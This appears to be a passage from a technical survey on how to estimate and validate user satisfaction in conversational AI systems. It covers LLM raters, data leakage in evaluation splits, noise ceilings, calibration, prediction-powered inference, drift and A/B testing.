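Knowing how a user rated earlier responses helps more. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, a language model compares responses that a user rated 3 with those rated 4 to infer what that user considers acceptable, then compares 4s with 5s to infer what the user considers excellent. The model uses only ratings from other kinds of tasks, so it might rate a travel-planning conversation using the user's ratings of recipe suggestions.

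In a test on 20 users, Qwen3-8B without this history found almost none of the dissatisfying responses (F-score 0.05). With the history its F-score was 0.35, and adjusting its scores to the user's past ratings raised this to 0.41. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, raised the F-score only to 0.42, though its weighted kappa with the users rose from 0.34 to 0.42. Both models had the history, so this comparison doesn't show how well GPT-5.4-mini would do without it. The users were mostly students in China planning things like trips and gifts, and other groups may be easier or harder to predict.

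*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) focuses on users whose ratings differ from the majority's. The data are 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which the people seeking help rated the supporter's messages from 1 to 5 during the chat. "Minority" here means users who were often dissatisfied, not an ethnic or social group. The researchers counted users as a minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were above 3, which applied to 18.6% of conversations.

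These users gave high ratings to 44% of messages that offered emotional support, such as reassurance, and to 33% of messages that offered information, made suggestions or asked questions. The majority group gave high ratings to 94% and 91% of these messages, respectively. The researchers trained one model for each group and sent each conversation to the model that assigned the conversation's text a higher probability.

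On the validation data, this raised the best model's F-score for finding low ratings from 0.24 to 0.60. But the same data were used to choose the best round of training, and much of the gain probably came from recognizing which users tend to give low scores. Among the majority of users, who are generally satisfied, the F-score fell from 0.21 to 0.08, so the model seems to have become worse at detecting occasional failures.

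The results on separate test data were more modest. A single estimator trained with guidance from the two group models had an F-score of 0.36 for low ratings and an average of 0.61 over both classes. GPT-4.1-mini, given a simple prompt, scored 0.40 on low ratings and 0.53 on average. The trained estimator therefore had a higher average F-score than the prompted model but was no better at finding dissatisfied users.

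### Whether a language model can replace annotators

Language models are cheap, fast and consistent. At the BoRP team's prices, even Qwen3-Max costs only about a tenth of a cent per session. But a consistent rater can repeat the same mistake every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each score 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave identical scores for 97% and 92% of responses, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. The humans' scores correlated at 0.97 with one another, so inconsistent human ratings can't explain the low correlations. The models also scored responses 23 and 10 points too high on average, and because their scores rarely change, running them again would not correct these errors.

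Newer models do better, though the studies differ too much for an exact comparison. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) used language models to judge suggested improvements to user interfaces. GPT-5.4 was too positive at first, and its kappa with the majority of human experts was 0.40. Adding one sentence that asked for conservative judgments raised this to 0.48, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.72.

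In some studies, a language model agrees with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, had people check pass-or-fail judgments by a language model. Kappa was 0.63 between the model and the annotators and 0.56 between annotators. But the annotators saw the model's evidence before deciding, which may have led them to agree with it. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) asked people and two models, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, which of two dialogues a user would find more satisfying. Kappa averaged 0.34 between the models and the people and 0.19 between people. Part of the difference came from ties, since people called 22% of pairs about the same, compared with 7% for GPT-5-mini and fewer than 1% for Gemma 4.

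A model can agree with annotators better than they agree with one another and still miss much of what their ratings have in common. If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.36, then by the correction formula for unreliable ratings, a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of many annotators would correlate at 0.60 with each one. A model that correlated at 0.45 would exceed the first figure but fall well short of the second. These results justify using the model in place of one more annotator for the same task, but they provide no evidence about users.

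The form of the question also matters. On replies where three or four of the five annotators agreed, Subasic and colleagues found that a language model's agreement with the most common human label was 0.80 for yes-or-no judgments and 0.38 for five-level scores. Where only two agreed, the figures were 0.755 and 0.34. Having only two options makes chance agreement more likely, but the gap is still another reason to ask a language model simple questions.

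Another worry is that language models prefer long, fluent answers, or answers like their own. Teams can check for a preference for length with a partial correlation, as Tiwari did. It estimates how closely the model's scores follow human scores among responses of similar length:

(r_MH − r_ML · r_HL) / √((1 − r_ML²)(1 − r_HL²))

If the model's scores correlate at 0.5 with human scores and 0.6 with length, and human scores correlate at 0.3 with length, the correlation between model and human scores after controlling for length is 0.42. Some of the agreement therefore comes from both sets of scores tending to rise with length. This isn't necessarily an error, since users may prefer more detail, but a model whose scores follow length twice as closely as human scores do will overrate padded answers.

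The evidence on models favoring their own answers is more reassuring, though limited. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with those of three trained annotators on emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations. The gap between GPT-4o's scores and the annotators' was about the same for its own conversations as for other models'. GPT-4o is now old, so a team whose assistant and rater come from the same developer should repeat the test.

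The hardest problem to fix is that the transcript may not show what the user wanted. This affects both language models and human annotators, and a better model does not solve it, so some of the money saved on annotation is better spent on asking users.

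## Testing an estimator against held-out ratings

A team tests an estimator by comparing its predictions with the ratings of conversations that were not used to build it. This is as necessary for a prompted large language model as for a trained network, because people usually adjust the prompt while looking at rated examples. The test setup can change the score more than the choice of model does.

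### Split by dialogue, user and task

Turns from the same call closely resemble each other. Interaction Quality (IQ) scores usually change by at most one point per turn, and many of the estimator's inputs are running totals, such as the number of repeated questions so far. If turn 7 of a call is in the training data and turn 8 is in the test data, the estimator can repeat the rating it learned for turn 7.

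*Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) shows how much this inflates scores. The study turned each of the 200 Let's Go calls into overlapping excerpts (turn 1, turns 1 to 2, turns 1 to 3 and so on) and labeled each excerpt with the IQ score of its last turn. It then divided the data into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine, once with the excerpts split at random and once with whole calls kept together.

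Ultes tested several new networks and two older estimators. One of the older ones was a network that Rach, Minker and Ultes had introduced in *Interaction Quality Estimation Using Long Short-Term Memories* (2017), and the other was a support vector machine, a standard classifier. The table gives their unweighted average recall (UAR):

| Estimator | Excerpts split at random | Whole calls kept together |
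|---|---|---|
| Network reading forward (LSTM) | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Network reading both ways (BiLSTM) | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Network from Rach and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The random split made the new networks look about 0.2 better than the older estimators, when the real advantage was 0.1 at most. It also made attention look harmful, although the BiLSTM with attention did best when the turns of each call were kept together. One warning sign was that the new networks beat the human annotators, whose average UAR against the final labels was 0.69. Even that figure is inflated, because each annotator's own scores helped to determine the labels.

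Even the results in the right-hand column may be slightly optimistic. The networks trained for up to 100 passes through the data, but the results come from stopping points between 8 and 82 passes. If Ultes picked these points by their scores on the test calls, the test data influenced the models. A safer method is to choose all settings on a separate validation set and use the test set only once.

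The same leak affects the bus-line study by Ultes and colleagues. They kept each call together when splitting the data for the translated expert scores, which reached a UAR of at most 0.35, but not for the estimator trained on users' ratings, which reached 0.50. The support vector machine's UAR fell by 0.11 when Ultes kept calls together, so the different splits could explain much of the gap between the two results.

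An estimator can still learn the habits of particular users when the data is split by dialogue. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* found that a user's past ratings help predict new ones even without judging the new response. An estimator that can tell users apart by their vocabulary, or by how well the system recognizes their speech, could use their past ratings in the same way.

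The Alexa studies don't rule this out. In 2019, Bodigutla and colleagues tested on a random 10% of 1,042 sessions from ten users, so each test user had probably contributed about 94 sessions to the training data. The users also shared 40 set goals, or about 26 sessions per goal, so most test sessions had the same goal as sessions in the training data. For the joint model in 2020, Bodigutla and colleagues again split the data by dialogue, not by user. Both studies show how well the estimators handle new conversations, but not new users.

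The data from Komma and colleagues are better evidence on this point. Their 3,569 dialogues came from 3,233 users, so few users could have been in both the training and held-out data. However, their estimator predicts annotators' ratings, which depend less on who the user was than users' own ratings do.

With only ten users, a team can train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate. It should also base its margin of error on the number of users. If each user contributes m dialogues and the estimator's errors on one user's dialogues have a correlation of r, then n dialogues are worth about

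n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. With 104 test dialogues from ten users and an r of 0.2, that is only 36. Resampling whole users, rather than single dialogues, gives a margin of error that takes this into account.

### Test on a domain the estimator has not seen

An estimator can learn that "no restaurants found" predicts a low rating without learning to recognize failure in general. To check for this, a team can leave one domain out of training and test the estimator on it.

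In a 2019 study, Bodigutla and colleagues held out 200 turns from a new application. The estimator's correlation with expert Response Quality (RQ) ratings fell from 0.79 on familiar multi-turn domains to 0.67, while its F-score for dissatisfying turns stayed about the same (0.78 and 0.79). It didn't necessarily find bad turns equally well, because a domain with more bad turns can have a higher F-score even if the estimator is no better there. For example, flagging every turn gives an F-score of 2b / (1 + b), where b is the share of bad turns. This is 0.46 when 30% are bad and 0.67 when half are. Amazon withheld the exact shares, so readers can't check whether they affected the comparison.

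The 2020 study by Bodigutla and colleagues also measured how many examples from a new domain the estimator needs. The researchers took 450 dialogues about recommending films and booking tickets, and added a growing share of them to the training and validation data:

| Share of the new domain's dialogues used | F-score for dissatisfying turns | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 10% (45 dialogues) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
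| 60% (270 dialogues) | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 90% (405 dialogues) | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Result across all domains, for comparison | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The researchers conclude that 10% was enough for the detection of dissatisfying turns to match the overall result, while the correlation needed 60%. This makes sense because detection only requires placing a turn on the correct side of 3, whereas correlation depends on how good or bad each turn was. The 45 dialogues covered just 6% of the domain's specific values, such as the names of theaters, so the estimator can't have improved mainly by memorizing them.

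Matching the overall result is a modest standard, though. The F-score in this domain reached 0.84 with training on 90% of the dialogues, so an estimator trained on 45 dialogues could still improve considerably. The test also covers only the turn-level estimator and expert ratings, so it doesn't show how many examples the joint model would need to predict users' ratings of whole dialogues in a new domain.

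A held-out domain may differ in more than its subject. On shopping questions, about half of the warnings from the estimator built by Komma and colleagues were wrong, compared with about a fifth on familiar domains. But the shopping dialogues were longer, averaging 4.8 turns instead of 2.6. They also had no natural session boundaries, so the researchers ended a dialogue after 180 seconds without activity, which may have joined unrelated requests. A team that sees a similar drop in performance should check how it divided the sessions before attributing the drop to the new subject.

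### Choose measures that fit the use

A single score rarely covers everything a team wants to do with an estimator. The measure should match the decision, and a simple rule should provide the baseline:

| Use | Measure | Baseline to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bad dialogues to review | Precision and recall for the bad class | Flag everything, or average the turn scores |
| Tracking average satisfaction | Predicted average minus actual average | The previous period's average |
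| Choosing between versions | Share of close pairs in the right order | Share of tasks that reached a normal end |
| Reacting during a call | UAR, with the scores available at that moment | Start at 5 and subtract a point for each repeated question |

When ratings are skewed, an estimator can score well on some measures by always guessing the same rating. Rach and colleagues counted 94% of their estimates as usable because they were within one point of the correct IQ score, although only 57% were exactly right. In the second set of bus calls, where 86% of the labels were 4 or 5, always guessing 4 would be within one point at least 86% of the time. Rach and colleagues used the first set, whose ratings may be more evenly spread, but to interpret the 94%, readers need to know how often a constant guess would be within one point on that set.

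*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether language models could predict which outputs of a personalized research assistant its users had disliked. For each disliked output, the researchers added two that the same user had liked, one of them similar in style, so knowing that a user was strict or preferred a certain style was little help. None of the four models beat a baseline that always answered "liked", which was right two-thirds of the time.

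An estimator's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, also depends on the share of bad dialogues in the test set. Suppose an estimator flags 80% of bad dialogues and 10% of good ones. If 30% of dialogues are bad, 77% of its warnings are correct. If only 5% are bad, as might happen in ordinary use, 30% are correct. A team that adds extra failures to its test set should recalculate precision using the share of bad dialogues in ordinary use.

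Artificial failures can also make the wrong method look better. Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened a customer service agent, mostly in ways that cut conversations short. Checking whether each conversation had finished ranked the 12 versions by task success slightly better than a language model did (ρ of 0.87 and 0.80). Across 25 ordinary agents, ρ was 0.94 for the language model but only 0.51 for the check, because 96.5% of failed conversations had ended normally.

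The language model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 overall, but it often misranked similar agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with less than 1% of other pairs. The 95% interval for the 31% figure was 12% to 50%, which the researchers calculated by resampling whole models because several of the 25 agents were the same model with different settings. Not ranking pairs whose scores differed by no more than sampling noise cut the error rate to 15% on the remaining pairs. For a team choosing between two similar versions, the error rate on similar pairs is more useful than the overall correlation.

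### Work out the noise ceiling

Errors in the test labels limit how well any estimator can score. The earlier formula for randomly flipped ratings also applies to accuracy: if a share e of binary labels is flipped, an estimator with a true accuracy of a will score

e + (1 − 2e)a

If 20% of the labels are flipped, a perfect estimator scores 80%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. A team that knows the flip rate e can recover the true accuracy from the score as (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90. A score well above 80% suggests that information has leaked from the training data or that the estimator has learned to predict the errors in the labels.

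As long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, random flips don't change which estimator scores higher on average, because the score still rises with the estimator's true accuracy. But flips shrink the difference between scores. If 20% of labels are flipped, estimators that are 90% and 85% accurate score 74% and 71% on average. Telling them apart by testing both on the same dialogues then takes nearly three times as many dialogues as it would with correct labels.

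The ceiling is much lower for finding rare failures. Suppose 10% of dialogues are bad and 20% of all labels are flipped. Out of 100 dialogues, 8 of the 10 bad ones keep the label "bad", and 18 good ones also receive it. A perfect estimator would flag only the 10 bad dialogues. Measured against these labels, it would have a precision of 0.80, a recall of 8 / 26 = 0.31 and an F-score of 0.44.

Label errors concentrated in one group of users can reverse the ranking of two estimators. Suppose 40% of test dialogues come from novices who always press "satisfied" out of politeness, although half of them are unhappy, while experienced users rate accurately. Then 20% of the labels are wrong. A perfect estimator agrees with all the experienced users and half of the novices, so it scores 80%. Another estimator judges 95% of experienced users correctly but predicts "satisfied" for every novice. It scores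 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 = 97%, although its true accuracy is only 77%. Adding test dialogues from the same users would not correct the ranking, and would make the team more confident in it.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two reference points for correlations. One is the correlation between each rater and the average of the others, which shows how well a typical person does. The other is the reliability of the averaged ratings, which the paper treats as the highest correlation an ideal model could reach. The true limit is the square root of the reliability, by the same reasoning as the earlier correction for unreliable experts.

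On the bus calls, pairs of annotators had a correlation of 0.72, so these formulas give about 0.78 for a typical annotator and √0.89 = 0.94 for the limit. The BiLSTM's correlation of 0.92 under the random split was therefore suspiciously close to that limit. With whole calls kept together, the best network reached 0.81, roughly as good as one more annotator.

The highest correlation an estimator could reach with users' own ratings is harder to calculate, because users rarely rate the same conversation twice. If such repeat ratings had a correlation of 0.7, the limit would be √0.7 ≈ 0.84. The joint model's correlation of 0.70 would then be 0.14 below the limit, compared with 0.30 below a perfect correlation. The limit would be lower for an estimator that has no information about the user, since it can't account for some users rating more generously than others.

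To estimate how many labels are wrong, a team can recheck a sample. *TamilEOT* (2026), which trained models to detect when telephone callers had finished speaking, did this with 197 clips. Labels were 99.3% accurate where two sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they didn't. The average, weighted by how common each case was, put the ceiling on a model's score at 97.1%. The best model scored 86%, so label errors were not what held it back. The recheck also needs checking, because the person who listened to the clips got three wrong.

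The pattern of an estimator's errors helps separate label noise from bias. Random label noise produces errors both above and below the label, mostly on items where raters disagreed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 99.5% of one automated judge's errors on a set of essays were below the human score, so noise can't explain them. On another task, the judge matched 46% of labels where the raters had disagreed but only 17% where they were unanimous, the opposite of what noise would produce. When most ratings are at the top of the scale, an estimator has little room to err upward, so a team should check the direction of errors on dialogues with middling ratings.

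Reaching the ceiling set by human agreement shows only that an estimator can predict the ratings. Bodhwani and colleagues found that two language models agreed with human satisfaction ratings (0.85 and 0.83) about as well as people agreed with one another (0.85), but those ratings were almost unrelated to whether the task had succeeded.

### Check calibration in each user group

An estimator is *calibrated* if its predictions are right on average. If it gives each dialogue in a group an 80% chance of satisfying the user, about 80% of them should. For ratings from 1 to 5, a team can compare the average prediction with the average rating at each level of the scale.

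An estimator can appear well calibrated overall because its errors for different groups of users cancel out. Suppose it rates novices' dialogues 0.4 points too high and everyone else's 0.1 too low. If novices account for 20% of dialogues, the average error is zero, and correlation within each group would not reveal the errors either. If an advertising campaign raises novices' share to 60%, the estimator overstates average satisfaction by 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.2 points, even if its errors within each group stay the same.

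The joint model's test was not designed to detect such errors. Bodigutla and colleagues reported results by dialogue system, not by user group, and a random 10% of their data would contain only about 47 dialogues from novices. If prediction errors have a standard deviation of one point, the average error for novices would be uncertain by about ±0.3, which is too much to detect a bias of 0.2. A team that cares about a small group should include extra dialogues from it in the test set, then weight the results to match the real mix of users.

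A few frequent users can also dominate a group. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* averages each user's scores before averaging across users, and the same method works for prediction errors.

An estimator's predictions can differ between groups of users without being wrong. Bodhwani and colleagues had language models play several types of customer. Anxious and skeptical customers achieved the same success rate (0.38), but their estimated satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7. A satisfaction estimator should reproduce such a difference if real users' ratings show it, but a task-success estimator should not. The test should therefore compare each group's predictions with that group's own labels.

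Corrections for one group may not help another. When the researchers adjusted the scores for each type of customer, the correlation with task success rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on the types used for fitting. On types left out of the fitting, the correlation was 0.68, slightly lower than with no correction. A team should collect ratings from each group it wants to correct for, and test the correction on different users from that group.

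### Check when each input becomes available

A test on stored conversations can include information that a live system would not yet have. In *Interaction Quality Estimation in Spoken Dialogue Systems Using Hybrid-HMMs* (Ultes and Minker, 2014), the most informative input for predicting a turn's IQ score was the previous turn's score. UAR was 0.82 when that score came from the annotators. A live system has no annotators, so it has to use its own previous estimate, which lowered UAR to 0.43. This was worse than the 0.47 to 0.60 of the study's three basic classifiers, which used no previous score, probably because one wrong estimate led to the next.

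The Alexa turn-level estimator has a subtler version of this problem. Although the network processes turns in order, at least four of its inputs for a turn use the user's next request: two measures of whether the user rephrased the request, the similarity of the two requests' intents, and the time between them. Bodigutla and colleagues nonetheless call the estimator causal, meaning that each score depends only on the current and earlier turns, and contrast it with the joint model, which reads the whole dialogue.

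These inputs are still useful during a conversation, because once a system receives the user's next request, it can score its previous response before choosing another. It can't use them to score a response before the user reacts, and the last response in a session has no next request. A team that needs immediate scores should remove these inputs and test the estimator again.

Ultes avoided the problem by cutting each call off at the turn to be scored, so the network could read in both directions without seeing later turns. This sensible choice also produced the overlapping excerpts that caused the leak between training and test data. Keeping whole calls together solved both problems.

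Some inputs to an estimator depend on usage history, which a new domain doesn't have. The 2019 estimator from Bodigutla and colleagues, for example, used the popularity of each topic among Alexa users. Without this input, the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.74 on single-turn domains and from 0.67 to 0.62 on the held-out application. The lower correlations are the safer guide for a new domain.

### Checklist for reading a published result

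- **Labels:** Did users or annotators provide the test ratings, and how many people were involved?
- **Split:** Could turns from one dialogue, sessions from one user, or attempts at one set goal be in both the training and test data?
- **Settings:** Did the researchers choose cutoffs, prompts or stopping points without looking at the test results?
- **New domains:** How far did the score fall on an unseen domain, and how many labeled dialogues did it take to recover?
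- **Baseline:** What share of the test dialogues was bad, and what would constant guessing or flagging everything score?
- **Margin of error:** Does it allow for several dialogues from the same user?
- **Ceiling:** What could a perfect estimator score against these labels, and is the result suspiciously close to it or above it?
- **Direction of errors:** Are the predictions mostly too high or too low, especially where raters agreed?
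- **User groups:** Do average predictions match average ratings for novices as well as experienced users?
- **Timing:** Would every input exist at the moment when the system needs the score?

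## Relying on the estimate in a live system

Once an estimator has done well on held-out ratings, a team can use it to track quality over time, compare two versions of the assistant, or train the assistant. Each use needs its own test. For tracking, the average prediction has to be accurate. For comparing versions, the estimator's errors have to be similar for both. For training, the predictions have to stay accurate even as training changes the assistant to raise them.

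### Correcting an average with a small rated sample

Cheap estimators such as BoRP can score every conversation, but the average score may be too high or too low. *Prediction-powered inference* corrects it with a small sample of real ratings. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for a mean:

Corrected mean = average prediction for all dialogues + average of (rating − prediction) in the rated sample

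Suppose 100,000 dialogues have an average predicted rating of 3.9. The team picks 400 of them at random, gets the users' ratings, and finds that the ratings are 0.3 below the predictions on average. The corrected mean is 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 1 / √400 = 0.05, and the 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 3.7. The average prediction adds almost no uncertainty because it covers so many dialogues.

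The correction works even if the estimator is biased, because the team can measure the bias on the rated sample. But the estimator has to be informative to reduce the number of ratings needed. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, averaging the 400 ratings without predictions gives a standard error of 0.07, and the team would need 784 ratings to reach 0.05.

A poor estimator can make the result less precise than the ratings alone. A common refinement therefore multiplies every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the standard error. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased for any fixed λ. With far more predictions than ratings, the best λ multiplies the standard error of the ratings alone by

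√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. When r is 0.7, as it was for the joint model, this is 0.71, which is worth about twice as many ratings. When r is 0.3 it is 0.95, and the estimator saves only about 9% of the ratings.

The estimator must also not have been trained on the rated dialogues. If it trained on the same 400, its predictions for them will be unusually close to the ratings, and the team will underestimate its bias. Song and colleagues show on housing data that this mistake makes intervals too narrow. A team with few ratings can split them into five parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other four.

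### Why users must not choose themselves

The correction assumes that the 400 dialogues represent the other 99,600. Suppose half of all users would rate their dialogue 1 point below the prediction and the other half 0.4 points above it. The average difference is −0.3, so the true mean is 3.6. If the unhappy half is three times as likely to leave a rating, it supplies 75% of the sample, and the average difference becomes

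0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 0.4 = −0.65

The "corrected" mean is then 3.25. If the happy half is three times as likely to respond, the "corrected" mean is 3.95, which is further from the true mean than the uncorrected 3.9. The standard error is still about 0.05 or less either way, so the team can't detect the error from the calculation.

Weighting can fix this if the response rate depends only on things the team has recorded. If novices respond half as often as experienced users, each novice's rating can count double. But here the response rate depends on the rating itself, and Song and colleagues find that every method they tested, including a plain average of the ratings, is biased in that case. Choosing the 400 users at random therefore helps only if most of them answer, and much of the problem returns if only 160 do.

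### Drift and when to collect new labels

A correction also goes out of date. If ratings averaged 0.3 points below predictions in March and 0.6 points below them in June, the March correction leaves June's estimated average 0.3 points too high, or six standard errors in the example above. This change in the relation between predictions and ratings is one form of *drift*.

An estimator can become less accurate when the assistant, its users or their requests change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. An estimator trained on older conversations would have had few examples of such requests.

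A team can watch for drift by collecting ratings for a small random sample every week. With 100 ratings a week and a standard deviation of 1, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1, so a shift from −0.3 to −0.6 should show within a week or two. Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take about eight weeks of ratings before the change and eight after it.

The sample also helps show what has changed. If ratings and predictions fall together, the assistant has probably become worse and the estimator is still working. If the gap between them changes but they still rank dialogues similarly, a new correction is enough. If the correlation falls, the estimator needs new training labels. Teams should collect extra ratings after they make a major release, open the assistant to a new group of users, or replace the language model inside the estimator.

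Without such a sample, a lack of alerts can be mistaken for good quality. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch of simulated tests, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a later set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored them noted possible bugs in 125. Most of these notes described faults in the shopping cart or in the step where customers confirm an order.

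None of these notes could stop a release. The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the model put nearly all of them under "brand voice". The scores also did not affect the gate, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks. Comparing the gate's decisions with a few human reviews would have exposed this problem, but a better language model would not have helped.

### How errors shrink a real difference

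To compare two versions of an assistant, a team can randomly assign conversations to them (an *A/B test*) and count how many the estimator flags as dissatisfied. The flagged share is

Flagged share = recall × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose the estimator flags 80% of dissatisfied dialogues and 10% of satisfied ones, and a new version cuts true dissatisfaction from 10% to 8%:

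- Old version: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 17%
- New version: 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 15.6%

The 2-point improvement appears as 1.4 points, because the errors multiply every difference by recall minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.7 here. The distortion is larger in relative terms, since a drop of one fifth looks like a drop of one twelfth. The team needs about 10,900 dialogues per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 3,200 if it knew the true labels. The larger sample is often feasible because predictions take little compute.

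Solving the equation for the true share undoes the shrinkage:

True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as raters. It restores the size of the difference but not the lost precision, because dividing by 0.7 also magnifies the random error. It can't be used for a gate that flagged nothing, like the coffee brand's, because recall and the false-alarm rate are both zero and the formula would divide by zero.

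The more serious danger is that the estimator's error rates differ between versions. Suppose the estimator relies partly on apologies, and the new version apologizes less when it fails, so recall falls to 0.6. If true dissatisfaction rises from 10% to 11%, the flagged share still falls from 17% to 15.5%. Applying the old version's error rates to both versions then gives estimates of 10% and 7.9%, so the correction makes the false improvement larger.

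Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with two language models that answered biology questions. One automated judge's recall minus its false alarm rate was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using a single correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better one was worse. A team should therefore measure the estimator's errors separately for each version, using some real ratings for both.

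### A live comparison of software agents

Chen and colleagues did this with OpenHands. They randomly assigned each new conversation to one of two versions of the coding agent, ran each test for two to three weeks, and collected at least 150 ratings per version. A random forest predicted ratings for the other sessions from 15 features, such as the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the user pushed code to a shared repository. For each version, they then calculated

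Estimated rating = average rating + λ · (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

If the rated sessions have an average prediction of 4.2, the unrated ones 4.0, and λ is 0.5, the formula lowers the average rating by 0.1. This allows for the rated sessions having gone better than usual, as far as the features can show it. The table gives the changes in satisfaction, with 95% intervals:

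| Change to the agent | Ratings only | Ratings and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing users the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Different memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The paper's main text gives slightly larger figures for the two model changes, 5.9% and 7.8%. These models date from 2025, so the results matter now mainly as a test of the method.

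Adding predictions narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average and made two more of the differences statistically significant. The intervals should have narrowed by only about 4%, because the estimator's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings on held-out sessions, and √(1 − 0.29²) = 0.96. In two of the tests, they narrowed by more than 60%, which would require a correlation above 0.9.

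This probably happened because the random forest had trained on the same ratings that the correction used. A logistic regression with a correlation of 0.24, which is much less able to memorize individual sessions, narrowed the intervals by only 3% to 6%, close to what the formula predicts. If the random forest did train on those ratings, the intervals in the right-hand column are too narrow, and the evidence for Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for showing the plan is weaker than it looks. The ratings alone show the preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5, so that result does not depend on the predictions.

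The same comparison shows why each version needs its own ratings. In rated sessions, users of the GPT-5 version sent fewer messages (an average of 13.5 versus 19.2) and pushed code less often (in 45% of sessions versus 61%). But signs that the agent had misunderstood the user were also less common (18% versus 28%). A language model looked for those signs in the users' messages, and a user who gives up early sends fewer messages that could contain them. An estimator that relied on these signs alone could have ranked GPT-5 higher.

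Benchmarks would have been a poor substitute for asking users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding and research benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Some of the user comparisons are based on as few as 35 ratings, so individual results could easily change with more data.

### Training an assistant on task success

Training a system on a measure can improve that measure without improving what users think of the system. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2002) tested this with NJFun, a telephone system that suggested things to do in New Jersey. The researchers identified 42 situations in which two actions were reasonable, such as confirming what the caller had said or moving on. In the first phase, 54 AT&T employees held 311 conversations with a version that chose between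 the two actions at random.

The reward was 1 if the system searched for exactly the activity, place and time in the caller's set task, and −1 if it didn't. From the recorded conversations, the researchers estimated which choices led to the highest reward. The learned system opened with a broad question, asked narrower ones if that failed, and confirmed mainly when speech recognition confidence was low. Another 21 employees then held 124 conversations with it:

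| Measure | Random choices | Learned choices | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 52% | 64% | 0.059 |
| Overall feedback (−1 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find a place (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| System understood me (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

None of the five opinion measures changed significantly, and three of them fell slightly. The second group had 21 people, which may have been too few to detect a modest improvement. The strict definition of success may also explain part of the result, since a call counted as a failure if the caller heard the right winery in a longer list, even though that caller may have been happy enough.

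The benefit also depended on how many tasks callers had already done. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on their third to sixth tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on their first two, although that drop could be due to chance. If most callers were new, the system might need retraining for them.

### Training an assistant on estimated quality

If optimizing task success doesn't change users' opinions, a team could optimize estimated quality instead. In *Quality-adaptive Spoken Dialogue Initiative Selection And Implications On Reward Modelling*, Ultes, Kraus and colleagues (2015) took a first step by having a bus information system adjust its questions to its estimate of Interaction Quality (IQ). When the estimate was 5, the system asked open questions. At 3 or 4, it asked for a specific detail but accepted others. Below 3, it accepted only the detail it asked for.

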